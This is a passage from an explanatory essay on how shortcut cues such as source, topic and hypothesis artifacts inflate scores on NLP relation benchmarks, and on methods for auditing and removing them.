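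Language models that write the pairs leave even stronger traces than people do. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's writers had received, and collected 133,629 training pairs from each. A BERT model that received only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on these datasets, compared with 72% on an SNLI sample of the same size. A much simpler classifier that used only ten words scored above 60% on each of the three datasets. GPT-4 tended to contradict a caption by placing the people in a swimming pool, and the phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in its training pairs. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may write more varied sentences, but a benchmark builder can run the same check on their output in minutes.

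Prompted models need a different version of the test, because they have no training set to delete anything from. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) describes "blind runs" for models that answer questions about images, in which the researcher repeats the evaluation with the images removed and the text unchanged. A researcher can do the same for text pairs by removing one of the two texts. A model that receives half a question may refuse to choose, and the paper's toolkit records this as an abstention, not as a wrong answer. The blind score may differ considerably from the score of a newly trained baseline, because the baseline shows what can be learned from the dataset, while a blind run shows what one particular model can do without the missing part, perhaps from memory or general knowledge.

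A high score from a model given only part of the input shows that this part contains information about the label. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such tests, points out that the score doesn't identify the cue. The score also doesn't show that a model given the whole input relies on that cue.

### Why a failed baseline does not clear a dataset

A partial-input score near chance is weaker evidence against a shortcut than it seems. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) show this by modifying SNLI to hide the label in two code words, one added to the premise and one to the hypothesis. The rows below give the premise word and the columns give the hypothesis word.

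| | B | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so one word alone gives no information about the label, but the two words together determine it. A model that receives both texts can therefore score 100% by learning nine combinations. If the dataset contains only the code words, no baseline that receives only one text can do better than chance.

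Match cues such as "same corpus" work the same way, and so does a shared topic if every topic is equally common under both labels. A partial-input baseline therefore cannot detect them, even with a better classifier.

Feng and colleagues also found a small effect of this kind in the real SNLI. Their BERT model scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 88.3% from both sentences. Adding only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy to 74.6%, which solved 15% of the pairs that the hypothesis-only model had got wrong. In one of these pairs, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying", the noun is "camera", and the right label is "contradiction". Several similar training pairs combine a child smiling at a camera with a hypothesis about a child crying. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the noun seems useless to a human reader, but it is arguably weak but real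 evidence, since people in front of cameras do tend to smile.

SICK may be a better example, because its hypothesis-only score in the table above is exactly what always guessing the most common label would give. Gururangan and colleagues cite work from 2014 in which negation and the number of shared words were highly predictive of SICK's inference labels. Shared words are a match cue, so a baseline given only the hypothesis misses them. But a negation in the hypothesis is part of that baseline's input, so the network may also have failed to learn a cue that was available to it.

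The DPR result is even less informative, because the hypothesis-only network scored at chance and so did the best model given both texts. A failed baseline is informative only if a full model does well on the same data. Otherwise, neither model has learned anything that predicts the labels, whether a cue or the relation itself.

### Predicting the label from a suspected cue

A researcher who suspects a particular cue can test for it directly by training a small classifier on that cue alone. The input can be the source of each text, the difference in length between the two texts, or a measure of how similar their topics are. This takes about as much work as a partial-input baseline, but it can also detect match cues, because the researcher can compute the cue from both texts. A test of this type predicted 79.63% of the Quora labels from three numbers.

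In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited a popular fake news corpus by training a classifier only on each article's subject heading. The corpus combines 21,417 articles from the news agency Reuters, labelled real, with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged, labelled fake. The classifier was right every time because real and fake articles use different headings (for example, "worldnews" is always real and "left-news" is always fake). The task involves single texts, but its labels follow the source, as they do when builders merge corpora for a relation benchmark.

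Few researchers would give a model the subject heading, so Verma removed it and looked for other leaks. The agency's name appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. In an ordinary random split, about 19% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set. Removing the name and the duplicates lowered a simple word-based classifier's F1 score only from 0.994 to 0.981.

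The rest of the cue is spread over the whole vocabulary. The classifier associated "said" and the names of weekdays with real articles, and "video" and "getty", from picture credits, with fake ones. With only 543 training articles, 2% of the usual number, it scored 0.933. After Verma deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights, it still scored 0.926. Deleting telltale words from another corpus would probably give a similar result.

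Sometimes the cue comes from how the data was prepared, not from the texts themselves. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes a task in which the model received each patent claim with passages from earlier documents. For 99.7% of the positive examples and none of the negative ones, the input also included the document the examiner had cited. The researchers found this late and withdrew the task.

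They had earlier caught another leak in data that matched public comments on proposed regulations with government agencies' responses. They counted a comment as successful if any of its matched responses reported a change. Comments with more responses had more chances to succeed, so the number of responses alone scored 0.695. When they instead labeled each comment by the majority of its responses, that score fell to 0.589.

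To build a topic baseline, one usually turns both texts into vectors, measures their similarity and chooses the cut-off that works best on the training pairs. But an encoder that recognises topics may also respond to paraphrase, so part of the "topic" score for duplicate questions may come from the relation itself. Human-assigned topic labels, or the share of nouns that the two texts have in common, are cruder and therefore easier to interpret.

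Zhu and colleagues compare the cue-only model with the full model by their log losses instead of their accuracies. They trained control models on punctuation, stopwords (words like "the" and "to") and the overlap between the two sentences, and estimated

information beyond the cues ≈ loss of the cue-only model − loss of the full model

By this measure, MultiNLI requires about 0.4 nats more than the Quora pairs, where a nat is the unit of log loss, but the number of labels alone could explain the difference. Guessing among three equally common labels gives a loss of 1.10 nats, and guessing between two gives 0.69. The measure works better within a single benchmark. In the earlier example with 20 topics and random negatives, a model that uses only the topics already has a loss of about 0.10 nats, so using the relation as well could reduce the loss by at most another 0.10.

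The formula also assumes that the cue and the relation are independent. Punctuation may be nearly independent of the relation, but topic isn't when the task is to find duplicate questions. The main weakness of cue-only baselines is that they test only the cues somebody thought of, so a low score rules out only the cue tested.

### Scoring each source separately

When a benchmark merges several sources, the next test requires no training. The researcher groups the test pairs by source and scores the full model's existing predictions within each group. A cue that only identifies the source is the same for all pairs in a group, so it can't help to rank them.

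Consider again the two merged datasets of 1,000 pairs each, in which 80% of the pairs from A and 20% of those from B are positive. Suppose a model gives every pair from A a high score and every pair from B a low one. A random positive comes from A with probability 0.8, and a random negative comes from B with probability 0.8. If both come from the same dataset they tie, which counts as half. The AUC on the merged test set is therefore:

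AUC = 0.8 × 0.8 + 1/2 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.80

All the scores tie within A and within B, so the AUC in each dataset is 0.50. The model looks fairly good on the merged data, but it has learned only which dataset each pair came from.

Accuracy would not reveal this, because it is 80% both on the merged data and within each dataset. A researcher who reports accuracy has to compare it with the accuracy of always predicting the most common label in each group, which here is also 80%.

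If the AUC falls from 0.90 on the merged data to 0.75 within each source, the difference comes from how the model ranks pairs from different sources. The 0.75 must come from something else, which could be the relation, topic or length. Researchers can also group the pairs by topic similarity and compare the scores in the same way. To check whether the model uses a hint as simple as both items in a pair coming from the same corpus, they need to score A–A, A–B, B–A and B–B pairs separately.

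The test requires both labels in every group, so it cannot be run on the fake news corpus, where Reuters supplied all the real articles and none of the fake ones. Verma observes that when no publisher has articles under both labels, the data cannot be used to distinguish a rule about truth from a rule about publishers. A relation benchmark with the same flaw needs new pairs before it can be used to determine what a model has learned.

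### Existing pairs on which the cue fails

A researcher can check how well the full model does on pairs where the cue points to the wrong answer. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test sets into pairs that their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and pairs that it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three models that used both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs but 72.7% on the hard ones. On one of the MultiNLI test sets, the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%.

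They conclude that the models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. The gap fits this explanation, but the hard pairs could also be harder for other reasons. A model that used only the hypothesis-only classifier's cues would make the same mistakes, so it would score close to zero on the hard pairs. This model scored 72.7% on them, so it must have used the premise for many.

The hard pairs also give only half of the comparison. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which studies models that look for the cause of an AI agent's failure, points out that

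accuracy of the full model − accuracy of the baseline = gains − losses

Gains are pairs that only the full model gets right, and losses are pairs that only the baseline gets right. On SNLI, the baseline gets 33.0% of the test pairs wrong. The full model gets 72.7% of these hard pairs right, so the gains are 0.330 × 72.7% = 24.0 points. It gets 6.6% of the remaining, easy pairs wrong, so the losses are 4.4 points. The difference of 19.6 points matches, apart from rounding, the gap between the full model's accuracy of 86.5% and the baseline's 67.0%. Accuracy on the hard pairs alone would not show whether a model's gains came with losses on the easy pairs.

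### New pairs that break the cue

To test whether a model uses a cue, a researcher ideally changes the cue, keeps the relation the same and sees whether the model's answers change. The researcher can also change the relation and keep the cue. Both methods require new pairs, and usually people to check them.

The simplest form of the second kind of change is to replace the random negatives with matched ones and run the model again without retraining it. The mismatched word pairs and the TACRED challenge set from an earlier section work this way. If the model accepts most of the new negatives, it can't reliably recognise the relation when the topic is the same. But matched negatives are harder for people too, and some may be unnoticed positives. A fair test therefore needs people to check the labels and, preferably, a human score on the same pairs.

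A contrast set stays closer to the original data, because someone makes only a small change to one text in each test pair so that the right label changes. Srikanth and Rudinger did this with inference pairs that a partial-input baseline had labelled correctly. They left the cue in the hypothesis unchanged and edited the context until a different label was right. Models given both the context and the hypothesis often changed their answers, which is the evidence for the claim in the paper's title that models can ignore context but don't. The result holds for the models and datasets in the study, and the same test could well give the opposite result on a benchmark with a stronger cue.

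Schuster and colleagues built a related test set for FEVER, in which models trained on the original data did significantly worse. As *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) explains, every claim and every piece of evidence in it appears with each label. An invented example shows the pattern:

| | Evidence: the bridge opened in 1932 | Evidence: the bridge opened in 1951 |
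|---|---|---|
| Claim: the bridge dates from 1932 | Supported | Refuted |
| Claim: the bridge dates from 1951 | Refuted | Supported |

On a symmetric test set, a model that receives only the claim, or only the evidence, would be right half the time. The design removes every cue that lies in one text alone, including those that nobody has identified. It doesn't protect against cues that depend on a match between the two texts. For example, a rule that accepts the claim whenever both texts contain the same year gets all four pairs right. A partial-input baseline can't find such cues for much the same reason.

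Changing the cue while keeping the relation gives the most direct evidence. *Auditing Failure Attribution* describes a test in which researchers edit the record of an agent's failed run to move a cue while leaving the error in place. Nothing else is different, so if the model's answer changes, the cue must be the cause. The researchers also measure accuracy, because a model that depends on the cue may become less accurate when the cue moves, even if its answer doesn't follow the cue to the new place. For a pair of arguments, one could rewrite a newspaper sentence in the style of a debating website and check that its meaning is the same. Rewriting can introduce its own traces, so a careful experimenter would also rewrite the sentence in its original style and compare the two rewrites.

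Researchers can partly automate the search for such cues. *DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024) looks for phrases in the training data that often go with one of the model's answers, then inserts each phrase into contexts that the model classifies as neutral. One model for film reviews answered "negative" for almost anything that contained "because he's", although the phrase expresses no opinion. The method found every shortcut that the researchers had planted in one dataset. It also finds phrases that are valid evidence of a good review, such as "the best movie", so a person has to sort the results. Because it searches for phrases, it would miss a cue such as a shared topic.

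An easier test is to check which words influenced the model most. Many programs highlight these words, but their results need checking. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which one common method gives the word "eastwood" the highest importance, two others give it the lowest, and a fourth gives it a middling value.

Researchers planted shortcuts in training data to test methods that highlight the words a model relies on. One shortcut was a pair of made-up words whose order determined the label, so neither word was informative by itself. They trained one model on the original data and another on the original data plus 20% with the planted words. On test texts labelled by the planted rule, the model trained with the planted words was right at least 99.7% of the time and the other was right 50% of the time, so the former must have been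 using the rule. Some popular highlighting methods still failed to rank the planted words near the top.

On the ordinary test sets, models with the planted rule scored at most 0.6 points lower on average than models without it, so the usual score would not have revealed the rule. Planting a cue is also a good way to check the other tests in this section. If an audit misses a planted match cue, then finding no such cue in the real data is only weak evidence that there is none.

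### Testing on another corpus

A model can also be tested on a different dataset for the same task. This takes little work if a suitable dataset exists, but the result is the hardest to interpret because the two datasets may define the relation differently, as the 17 datasets of arguments did.

The second dataset may also have noisier labels. If a share e of its labels are wrong at random and there are two labels, a model that is really right with probability a will have a measured accuracy of:

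measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

A model that is right 92% of the time would drop to 83.6% on a second dataset in which 10% of the labels are wrong, even if it relied on no shortcut. A model trained on the second dataset itself provides a comparison. If it also scores only 84%, the first model's drop is little evidence of a shortcut.

A cross-corpus test can also mislead, because it detects only shortcuts that the two datasets don't share. Proebsting and Poliak took a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and tested it on the pairs that GPT-4 had written. It scored 88%, compared with 72% on SNLI. The model never received a premise, so it can't have learned inference, yet it would have passed a cross-corpus test. GPT-4 had followed the same instructions as SNLI's writers, and its hypotheses apparently contained similar cues.

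Label proportions can also differ, which changes scores such as F1 even if the model is as good as before. In his audit, Verma tries to separate this effect from a real loss of ability. He trained models on some subjects from the fake news corpus and tested them on others, for example training on real articles about politics and testing on real articles about world news. Fake articles made up 46% of the ordinary test set and 12% of the one with new subjects. The best word-based model's F1 score fell from 0.991 to 0.807.

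Verma then removed real articles at random from the new test set until 46% of those left were fake, and the score rose to 0.943. He concludes that most of the fall came from the changed proportions of real and fake articles and a cut-off that no longer suited them.

This depends on the order in which one makes the comparison. On familiar subjects, the model caught 98.8% of the fake articles and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the real ones. On new subjects it caught 95.0% and, as its precision of 0.70 implies, wrongly flagged about 5.5%. These rates don't depend on how many articles of each kind there are, so one can calculate the F1 score for every combination:

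| | 46% fake | 12% fake |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates on familiar subjects | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Error rates on new subjects | 0.943 | 0.807 |

The 0.973 is a calculation, and the other three are Verma's results. The change in proportions doesn't explain the fall, because on its own it would have lowered the score by less than 2 points. Another of his tests supports this figure. When he split the articles by date, the later test set had 11% fake articles, and the score was 0.977. The change in error rates alone would have lowered the score by about 5 points. Most of the 18-point fall occurs only when both change together, because a higher rate of false alarms lowers the score much more when nearly all the articles are real.

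Verma estimates the lost ability from average precision, which summarises precision over all possible cut-offs and fell from 0.9995 to 0.948. He describes this measure as unaffected by the proportions, but precision falls when there are more real articles to flag by mistake, so some of the drop comes from the proportions. The AUC depends on neither a cut-off nor the proportions, and it fell from 0.9995 to 0.987. The model had therefore become worse at ranking articles but was still very good at it. This is to be expected, because the real articles in both test sets came from Reuters and the source cue was still there.

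A larger model, DistilBERT, did better on familiar subjects (an F1 of 0.999) but far worse on new ones (0.259), where it labelled almost every article fake. Its AUC on the new subjects was still 0.965, so much of the drop was due to a badly placed cut-off, though it also ranked the articles less well than the word-based model did. The problem did not show up during training because the articles that Verma had set aside for choosing the best version covered the same subjects as the training set, and the model scored 0.9995 on them.

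Finally, Verma tested the models on LIAR, a set of short political statements that fact-checkers had rated. The AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, and none of the models was as accurate as always answering "real". This supports his view that the models had learned to recognise publishers. But the two corpora also differ in other ways. The articles average 415 words and the statements 18. Articles were labelled "fake" if they came from a flagged outlet, whereas statements were labelled false if fact-checkers had examined and rejected them. The test shows that a score of 99% on the first corpus is no evidence that a model can judge the statements in LIAR, but we can't tell from it how much of the failure is due to the source cue.

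### A worked audit

The following audit and its numbers are invented. Suppose a benchmark asks whether one argument supports another. Half of the 1,000 test pairs are positive, and the negatives are random pairs. In the last row, the positives are the same, but the negatives are unrelated pairs on the same topic.

| Test | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|
| Full model | 92% |
| Second text alone | 51% |
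| Topic similarity alone | 88% |
| Full model, same-topic negatives | 58% |

Based on the 92% score, we can expect the model to be right about nine times in ten on new pairs from this collection with random negatives, whether or not it uses a shortcut.

The 51% is consistent with chance, since the standard error for 1,000 pairs is about 1.6 points. This suggests that the second text alone contains no strong cue that this baseline could learn. The first text needs a baseline too. If that baseline also fails, the full model must be comparing the texts in some way, but this doesn't prove that it recognises support.

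That would be premature, because comparing topics is also a comparison, and it scores 88%, within 4 points of the full model. The topic rule's score shows that the cue is in the data, but not that the model uses it, since a model that recognised support could also score 92%. Nor do the 4 points measure the model's understanding, because they are the net of its gains and losses relative to the topic rule. The rule fails on 12% of the pairs. The full model might get only a third of these right and lose nothing elsewhere, or it might get all of them right and lose 8 points on pairs that the rule gets right. The researcher can find out by checking the model's answers on the 120 pairs that the rule gets wrong.

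The model's 58% accuracy can be split by label. Suppose the model accepts 94% of the positives, which are the same in both versions of the test. It must then reject 90% of the random negatives to reach 92% accuracy, but only 22% of the same-topic negatives to reach 58%. It would therefore accept 78% of unrelated arguments on the same topic, compared with 10% of random ones. A firm that used this model to search for supporting arguments would mostly get arguments on the right topic, whether or not they gave support.

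The model may still rank supporting arguments above others on the same topic but use too low a cut-off because random negatives were so easy to reject. The AUC on the same-topic test set would show whether this is the case. If it is 0.90, a new cut-off would solve most of the problem, but if it is 0.60, the model can barely tell the pairs apart.

A low AUC on the new pairs could mean either that the model relies on topic or that the pairs are too difficult. To find out which, one can have people label the pairs without seeing the original labels, and train a second model of the same kind on other same-topic negatives. If the people agree with the labels 90% of the time and the second model reaches 85%, the pairs are not too difficult, and the first model most likely failed because its training never required it to use more than the topic.

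## How can benchmarks and training sets be built so that the shortcut does not pay?

Keeping a cue out of a dataset is easier than removing it later, because a builder who is still collecting pairs can choose which ones to include. Once the dataset is finished, researchers can only reweight pairs, delete some of them, or change how the model trains on them.

### Choosing the pairs

The basic rule is to take unrelated pairs from the same sources as related ones. For example, if a benchmark tests whether one argument supports another, and its related pairs are posts from a debating website, its unrelated pairs should also be posts from that website, preferably from the same debate. A model then can't predict the label from the source or the topic.

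If a benchmark merges several sources, each source also needs the same share of positives. In the earlier example, dataset A had 800 related and 200 unrelated pairs, and dataset B had the reverse. The builder could discard 600 pairs with the more common label from each dataset. Predicting the label from the source would then score 50% instead of 80%, but only 800 of the 2,000 pairs would remain. Adding 600 pairs with the rarer label to each dataset would also work and would keep all 2,000 pairs, but people would have to find and label the new ones.

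To remove a match cue such as "same corpus means related", the builder has to equalise the label shares within each combination of sources (A–A, A–B, B–A and B–B). If they are equal only within each source, a model can still use the cue. If the two corpora have no related pairs between them, it's simplest to leave out cross-corpus pairs.

A builder can remove single-item cues by using each text under both labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give the example of VQA 2.0, a dataset of questions about images. Its makers took each question and image from an earlier version and added a second image for which the same question has a different answer. A benchmark of arguments could likewise pair each claim with one statement that supports it and another on the same topic that doesn't. The second statement should support some other claim, or it would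 become a cue itself.

Builders can also edit existing examples. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues show in *Competency Problems* (2021) that edits remove the link between single words and labels only if they change the label about half the time. The proof needs strong assumptions, but results from two edited datasets are consistent with it. In BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, the label changed in 43% of edits for the median word, and almost no word in the edited questions still had a detectable link with the answer. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the links were about as strong as before. Always changing the label reverses a link instead of removing it. For example, if 70% of the reviews that mention an actor are positive and the edits keep his name, 70% of the edited versions will be negative.

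Sometimes the labels depend on a cue, so the builder has to hide it. *Matching the Blanks* labels pairs of sentences automatically, treating two sentences as expressing the same relation if they mention the same two entities. A model could get every label right by comparing names, so the paper replaces names at random with a blank. If each name had a 30% chance of staying, for example, only 9% of sentences would still contain both. Some of the negative pairs also share one name, such as a sentence saying that Brian Kernighan published *Software Tools* and another saying that he worked at Bell Labs alongside the creators of Unix.

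Where nobody has matched the negatives by hand, a model can find them. Gillick, Kulkarni and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Dense Representations for Entity Retrieval*, trained a model to link names in a text to the right Wikipedia entries. With random wrong entries as negatives, it could usually succeed by comparing the name with the entry's title. That doesn't help with a report that "Costa" has not played since an AC Milan forward struck him, because Costa Coffee matches the name as well as the footballer Jorge Costa does. Gillick and colleagues found such negatives as follows:

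1. They trained a first model with random negatives.
2. For each name in its context, they retrieved the ten entries that this model considered most similar.
3. They added every entry that the model ranked above the right one as a negative, continued training, and repeated the search with the improved model.

They report that this greatly improved retrieval compared with random negatives alone.

### The cost of close negatives

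The method of Gillick and colleagues relies on each name having exactly one right entry. They warn that in a task such as paraphrasing, the negatives a model finds this way could be unlabelled positives. Random pairs rarely cause this problem, because few of them are positives. But if a builder searches for the most similar questions and labels them all "not a duplicate" when 10% are duplicates, a perfect model would score only 95% on a test set made up of equal numbers of these pairs and true duplicates. Training on such pairs would teach a model to reject some of the clearest duplicates.

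People should therefore check the close negatives, at least in the test set. Training sets are often too large for that, so Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, make the closeness adjustable. Their method trains without labels and favours negatives that the model currently finds similar to a given example:

chance of selection ∝ e^(β × similarity)

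At β = 0, all candidates are equally likely to be selected as negatives. At β = 5, a candidate with a similarity of 0.9 is about 55 times as likely to be selected as one with a similarity of 0.1. A higher β gives the model more to learn from each negative, but it also selects more hidden positives. Robinson and colleagues estimate how much these hidden positives contribute to the loss and subtract that amount. The correction is approximate, so the best β is a compromise. They report better results on image, graph and text data.

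A database can provide close negatives that are less likely to be wrong. *Enhancing Document Retrieval for Curating N-ary Relations in Knowledge Bases* (Wang, 2025) trains a search model on medical records that each link a gene, a variant of it and a treatment to a publication. The negatives for a record include publications from other records that share some but not all of these items. The reasoning is that experts usually record every relation they find in a paper, so a relation they didn't record for a paper probably isn't in it. On a 100-point measure of how well the first ten results are ranked, the system scored 5.7 and 3.7 points higher than the best competing system on two test collections. The system also uses a new loss function, so better negatives explain only part of the gain.

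Training only on close negatives can also leave a model unable to reject easy pairs, as happened with the WikiQA models. To avoid this, Gillick and colleagues kept the random negatives in training and weighted both kinds equally. The encoder experiment described earlier compared the two kinds but did not test a mixture.

A test set should also contain both kinds, with a separate score for each. Otherwise the result depends largely on the mixture the builder chooses. In the earlier example with 20 topics, the topic rule scores from 50% to 97.5%, depending on the mixture. Careful splits, such as HITS and lexical splits, don't replace this, because they don't control whether the two items in a test pair match.

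### Reweighting an existing dataset

Zhang and colleagues left the Quora question pairs unchanged but weighted them differently. Their method needs a leaked feature, l, which here consists of the three numbers describing how the dataset pairs questions. The weights undo the filter described earlier, in which the builder wants either a duplicate (S = 1) or a non-duplicate (S = 0) and keeps only pairs whose label matches S.

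The first step is to estimate p, the share of duplicates among pairs in the dataset with a given l. Zhang and colleagues divided the data into 100 parts and estimated p for the pairs in each part with random forests trained on the other 99, so no pair's label influenced its own estimate.

The second step is to work out how often the builder wanted a duplicate for that l. Let π be the share of duplicates before selection. A duplicate stays in the dataset with probability P(S = 1 | l) and a non-duplicate with probability P(S = 0 | l), so

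p = π × P(S = 1 | l) / [π × P(S = 1 | l) + (1 − π) × P(S = 0 | l)]

The two probabilities of S add up to 1, so one can solve for the first:

P(S = 1 | l) = (1 − π) × p / [(1 − π) × p + π × (1 − p)]

Finally, each pair with label y gets the weight 1 / P(S = y | l), so pairs that were more likely to be selected count for less.

Suppose duplicates and non-duplicates were equally common before selection (π = 0.5). The formula then reduces to P(S = 1 | l) = p. If 90 of 100 pairs with the same l are duplicates, the weights are:

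| Label | Pairs | P(S = y given l) | Weight of each pair | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 90 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 100 |
| Not a duplicate | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |

Both labels now have the same total weight, so knowing l no longer helps to predict the label. With a different π, the weights would make the share of duplicates in every group equal to π.

The weighting gives a few pairs a great deal of influence. The ten non-duplicates carry half the weight, and by a standard formula, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), the 100 pairs are equivalent to only 36 equally weighted ones. On the real data, the weights ranged from 0.51 to 4,953, so the heaviest pair counted as much as about 9,700 of the lightest. To keep training stable, Zhang and colleagues sampled pairs in proportion to their weights instead of multiplying each pair's loss by its weight.

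They trained the same neural network with and without weights and scored both versions in both ways on the Quora test set. The results for the neural networks are averages of ten runs.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same answer | 50.00% | 51.62% |
| The three numbers alone | 79.63% | 54.40% |
| Network trained without weights | 83.97% | 78.76% |
| Network trained with weights | 82.90% | 80.11% |

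Weighting removed most of the advantage of the three numbers. Zhang and colleagues attribute what remained to errors in the estimated probabilities. When P(S = y | l) is close to zero, a small error in it changes the weight a lot.

The ranking of the two networks also reversed. This is weak evidence for the method by itself, because the second network was trained with the same weights used in the second column. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested both networks on two other datasets without weights. Weighted training raised accuracy from 51.94% to 56.77% on MSRP and from 64.95% to 66.05% on the relatedness labels of SICK.

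The MSRP result is less impressive than it looks because about two thirds of the pairs in MSRP are paraphrases, so always answering "paraphrase" would beat both networks. Answering "duplicate" more often would raise a network's score on MSRP and on the pairs of identical questions, where weighted training also helped. The gain on SICK is harder to explain this way because its two labels are about equally common, but it is only 1.1 points.

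The method assumes that l and the label were independent before selection, and that the builder's intention depended only on l. The first assumption may not hold for the Quora pairs, because two questions that the dataset pairs with the same third question probably resemble each other, so they may be duplicates more often than other candidate pairs. If the builder also favoured certain wordings, the second assumption would be false and the weights would not correct for it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how far the assumptions hold for Quora.

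Reweighting fails when one label never occurs with some value of l. If all 100 pairs in the example were duplicates, P(S = 0 | l) would be zero and the weight of a non-duplicate would be 1/0. An estimate slightly above zero wouldn't help, because the dataset would still contain no non-duplicates with that value of l to weight. The only fix is to add new pairs. The fake news corpus in the previous section has this flaw, as does any benchmark whose negatives all take their second text from another corpus.

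### Filtering easy pairs and discounting the cue

Adversarial filtering removes the pairs that models classify too easily, so unlike reweighting, it doesn't require the researcher to know the cue. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) studies a method called AFLite. It takes a language model trained on a small part of the data and uses its internal representations as input to many simple classifiers, each trained on a random portion of the remaining pairs. A pair's score is the share of classifiers not trained on it that label it correctly. AFLite deletes the pairs with the highest scores, then repeats the process.

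Le Bras and colleagues reduced SNLI from 550,000 to 182,000 training pairs in this way. They then tested RoBERTa on HANS, a set of inference pairs whose hypotheses reuse words from the premise. On the HANS pairs where the hypothesis is a continuous piece of the premise but doesn't follow from it, accuracy was 28.2% after training on all of SNLI, 19.6% after training on 182,000 random pairs, and 46.3% after training on the filtered ones. Filtering therefore reduced the model's reliance on word overlap, even though nobody had specified that cue, but accuracy was still slightly below the 50% expected from guessing between "follows" and "doesn't follow".

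Filtering works less well for making test sets. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four test sets with 18 models. The ranking of models often depended on which model had done the filtering, and models based on the same pretrained model as the filter did especially badly. Pairs whose labels people disagreed about are hard for a classifier to predict, so filtering kept a disproportionate number of them. Comparisons on a filtered test set may therefore depend mainly on the least reliable labels.

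Another option is to keep all the pairs but use a cue-only model during training. The researcher first trains a model on the cue alone, such as the hypothesis without the premise, then trains the main model together with it, so that the main model only has to add what the cue doesn't explain. At test time, the researcher uses only the main model. Le Bras and colleagues describe versions of this method by He and others and by Clark and others.

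Suppose the two models' log-odds are added together, and the main model starts out neutral. When the cue-only model gives the right label a probability of 90%, the main model has little to correct. The gradient on the main model's output is nine times as large for a pair where that probability is 10%. The main model therefore learns mostly from pairs on which the cue fails.

On sentences with replaced names, CoRE, the method in *EntRED* that corrects for answers based on names alone, did hardly better than stating the types of the names. Its improvement may therefore not depend on that correction.

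The main limitation of removing a known cue is that somebody has to identify it first. The removal can also be incomplete. In another variant, the main model is trained against a second model that learns to predict the cue from the main model's internal representations. Le Bras and colleagues cite a study by Elazar and Goldberg in which this kind of training reduced but did not eliminate the information about writers' demographic traits in representations of their texts.

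### Should every correlation go?

All these methods assume that somebody has decided which correlations are shortcuts. Gardner and colleagues propose a strict rule that no single feature should predict the label in any task meant to test language understanding. Even "amazing" should appear equally often in positive and negative reviews, because a competent reader knows that negation or sarcasm can reverse its meaning. They accept that using the word makes sense if the goal is just to classify reviews accurately, but they want to measure whether a model understands how language expresses an opinion.

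They also show why such correlations are hard to avoid. Suppose the people who build a dataset reject a share r of the negative examples that contain "amazing". If the word was evenly divided before, the share of positives among the examples with "amazing" becomes:

P(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.2 this is 55.6%. More data from the same people would not bring it back to 50% and would only make the imbalance easier to detect. With 100 examples, 55.6% is 1.1 standard errors above 50%, which could easily be chance, but with 10,000 examples it is 11 standard errors. In SNLI, Gardner and colleagues found strong statistical evidence that a very large number of words are linked to particular labels, including ordinary words such as "for" and "to" (neutral) and "near" (entailment).

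Models seem to pick up these weak links. Gardner and colleagues took a model trained on SNLI and gave it single words in place of sentences. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the strongest evidence of a link to that label against the 50 words with the weakest. The model gave the label a probability 8 to 15 points higher for the first group. However, a one-word input is very unnatural, and a model may treat the same words differently within a sentence.

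Eisenstein replies that single features predict labels in almost any realistic text, even where there is no bias. In reviews of the form "the pizza was delicious" and "the pizza wasn't delicious", the word "delicious" gives no information about the verdict only if reviewers negate it exactly half the time. People don't write that way, and a larger vocabulary adds more such conditions. Balance doesn't make a word irrelevant either, since changing "was" to "wasn't" still reverses the verdict in a perfectly balanced set of such reviews.

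He would instead focus on features that predict the label even though changing them would not change it, such as the actors named in a film review. These links are fragile because they depend on what people happen to write about. By contrast, the link between "delicious" and praise breaks only if people start negating the word much more often or its meaning changes.

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing can't succeed even on its own terms. Their example is a training set with four short reviews:

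| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each word appears once under each label, so the set passes Gardner and colleagues' test. But a model can memorise the four phrases, and it may then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". One could also balance pairs of words, then longer combinations, but once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, nothing in the data predicts the label.

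The argument applies particularly well to relations, because match cues have the same structure as the four reviews. Balancing each text separately leaves such a cue in place, but balancing every combination of texts would also remove the relation, which is itself a property of the combination. A builder therefore has to decide which combinations are cues, and cannot do so with any statistical test of the labels.

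Schwartz and Stanovsky also consider full balance undesirable, because readers constantly fill gaps with default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy. A dataset in which recipients are unhappy half the time would not teach a model that assumption. Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge that partial balancing helps against some cues, but they object to making complete balance the goal.

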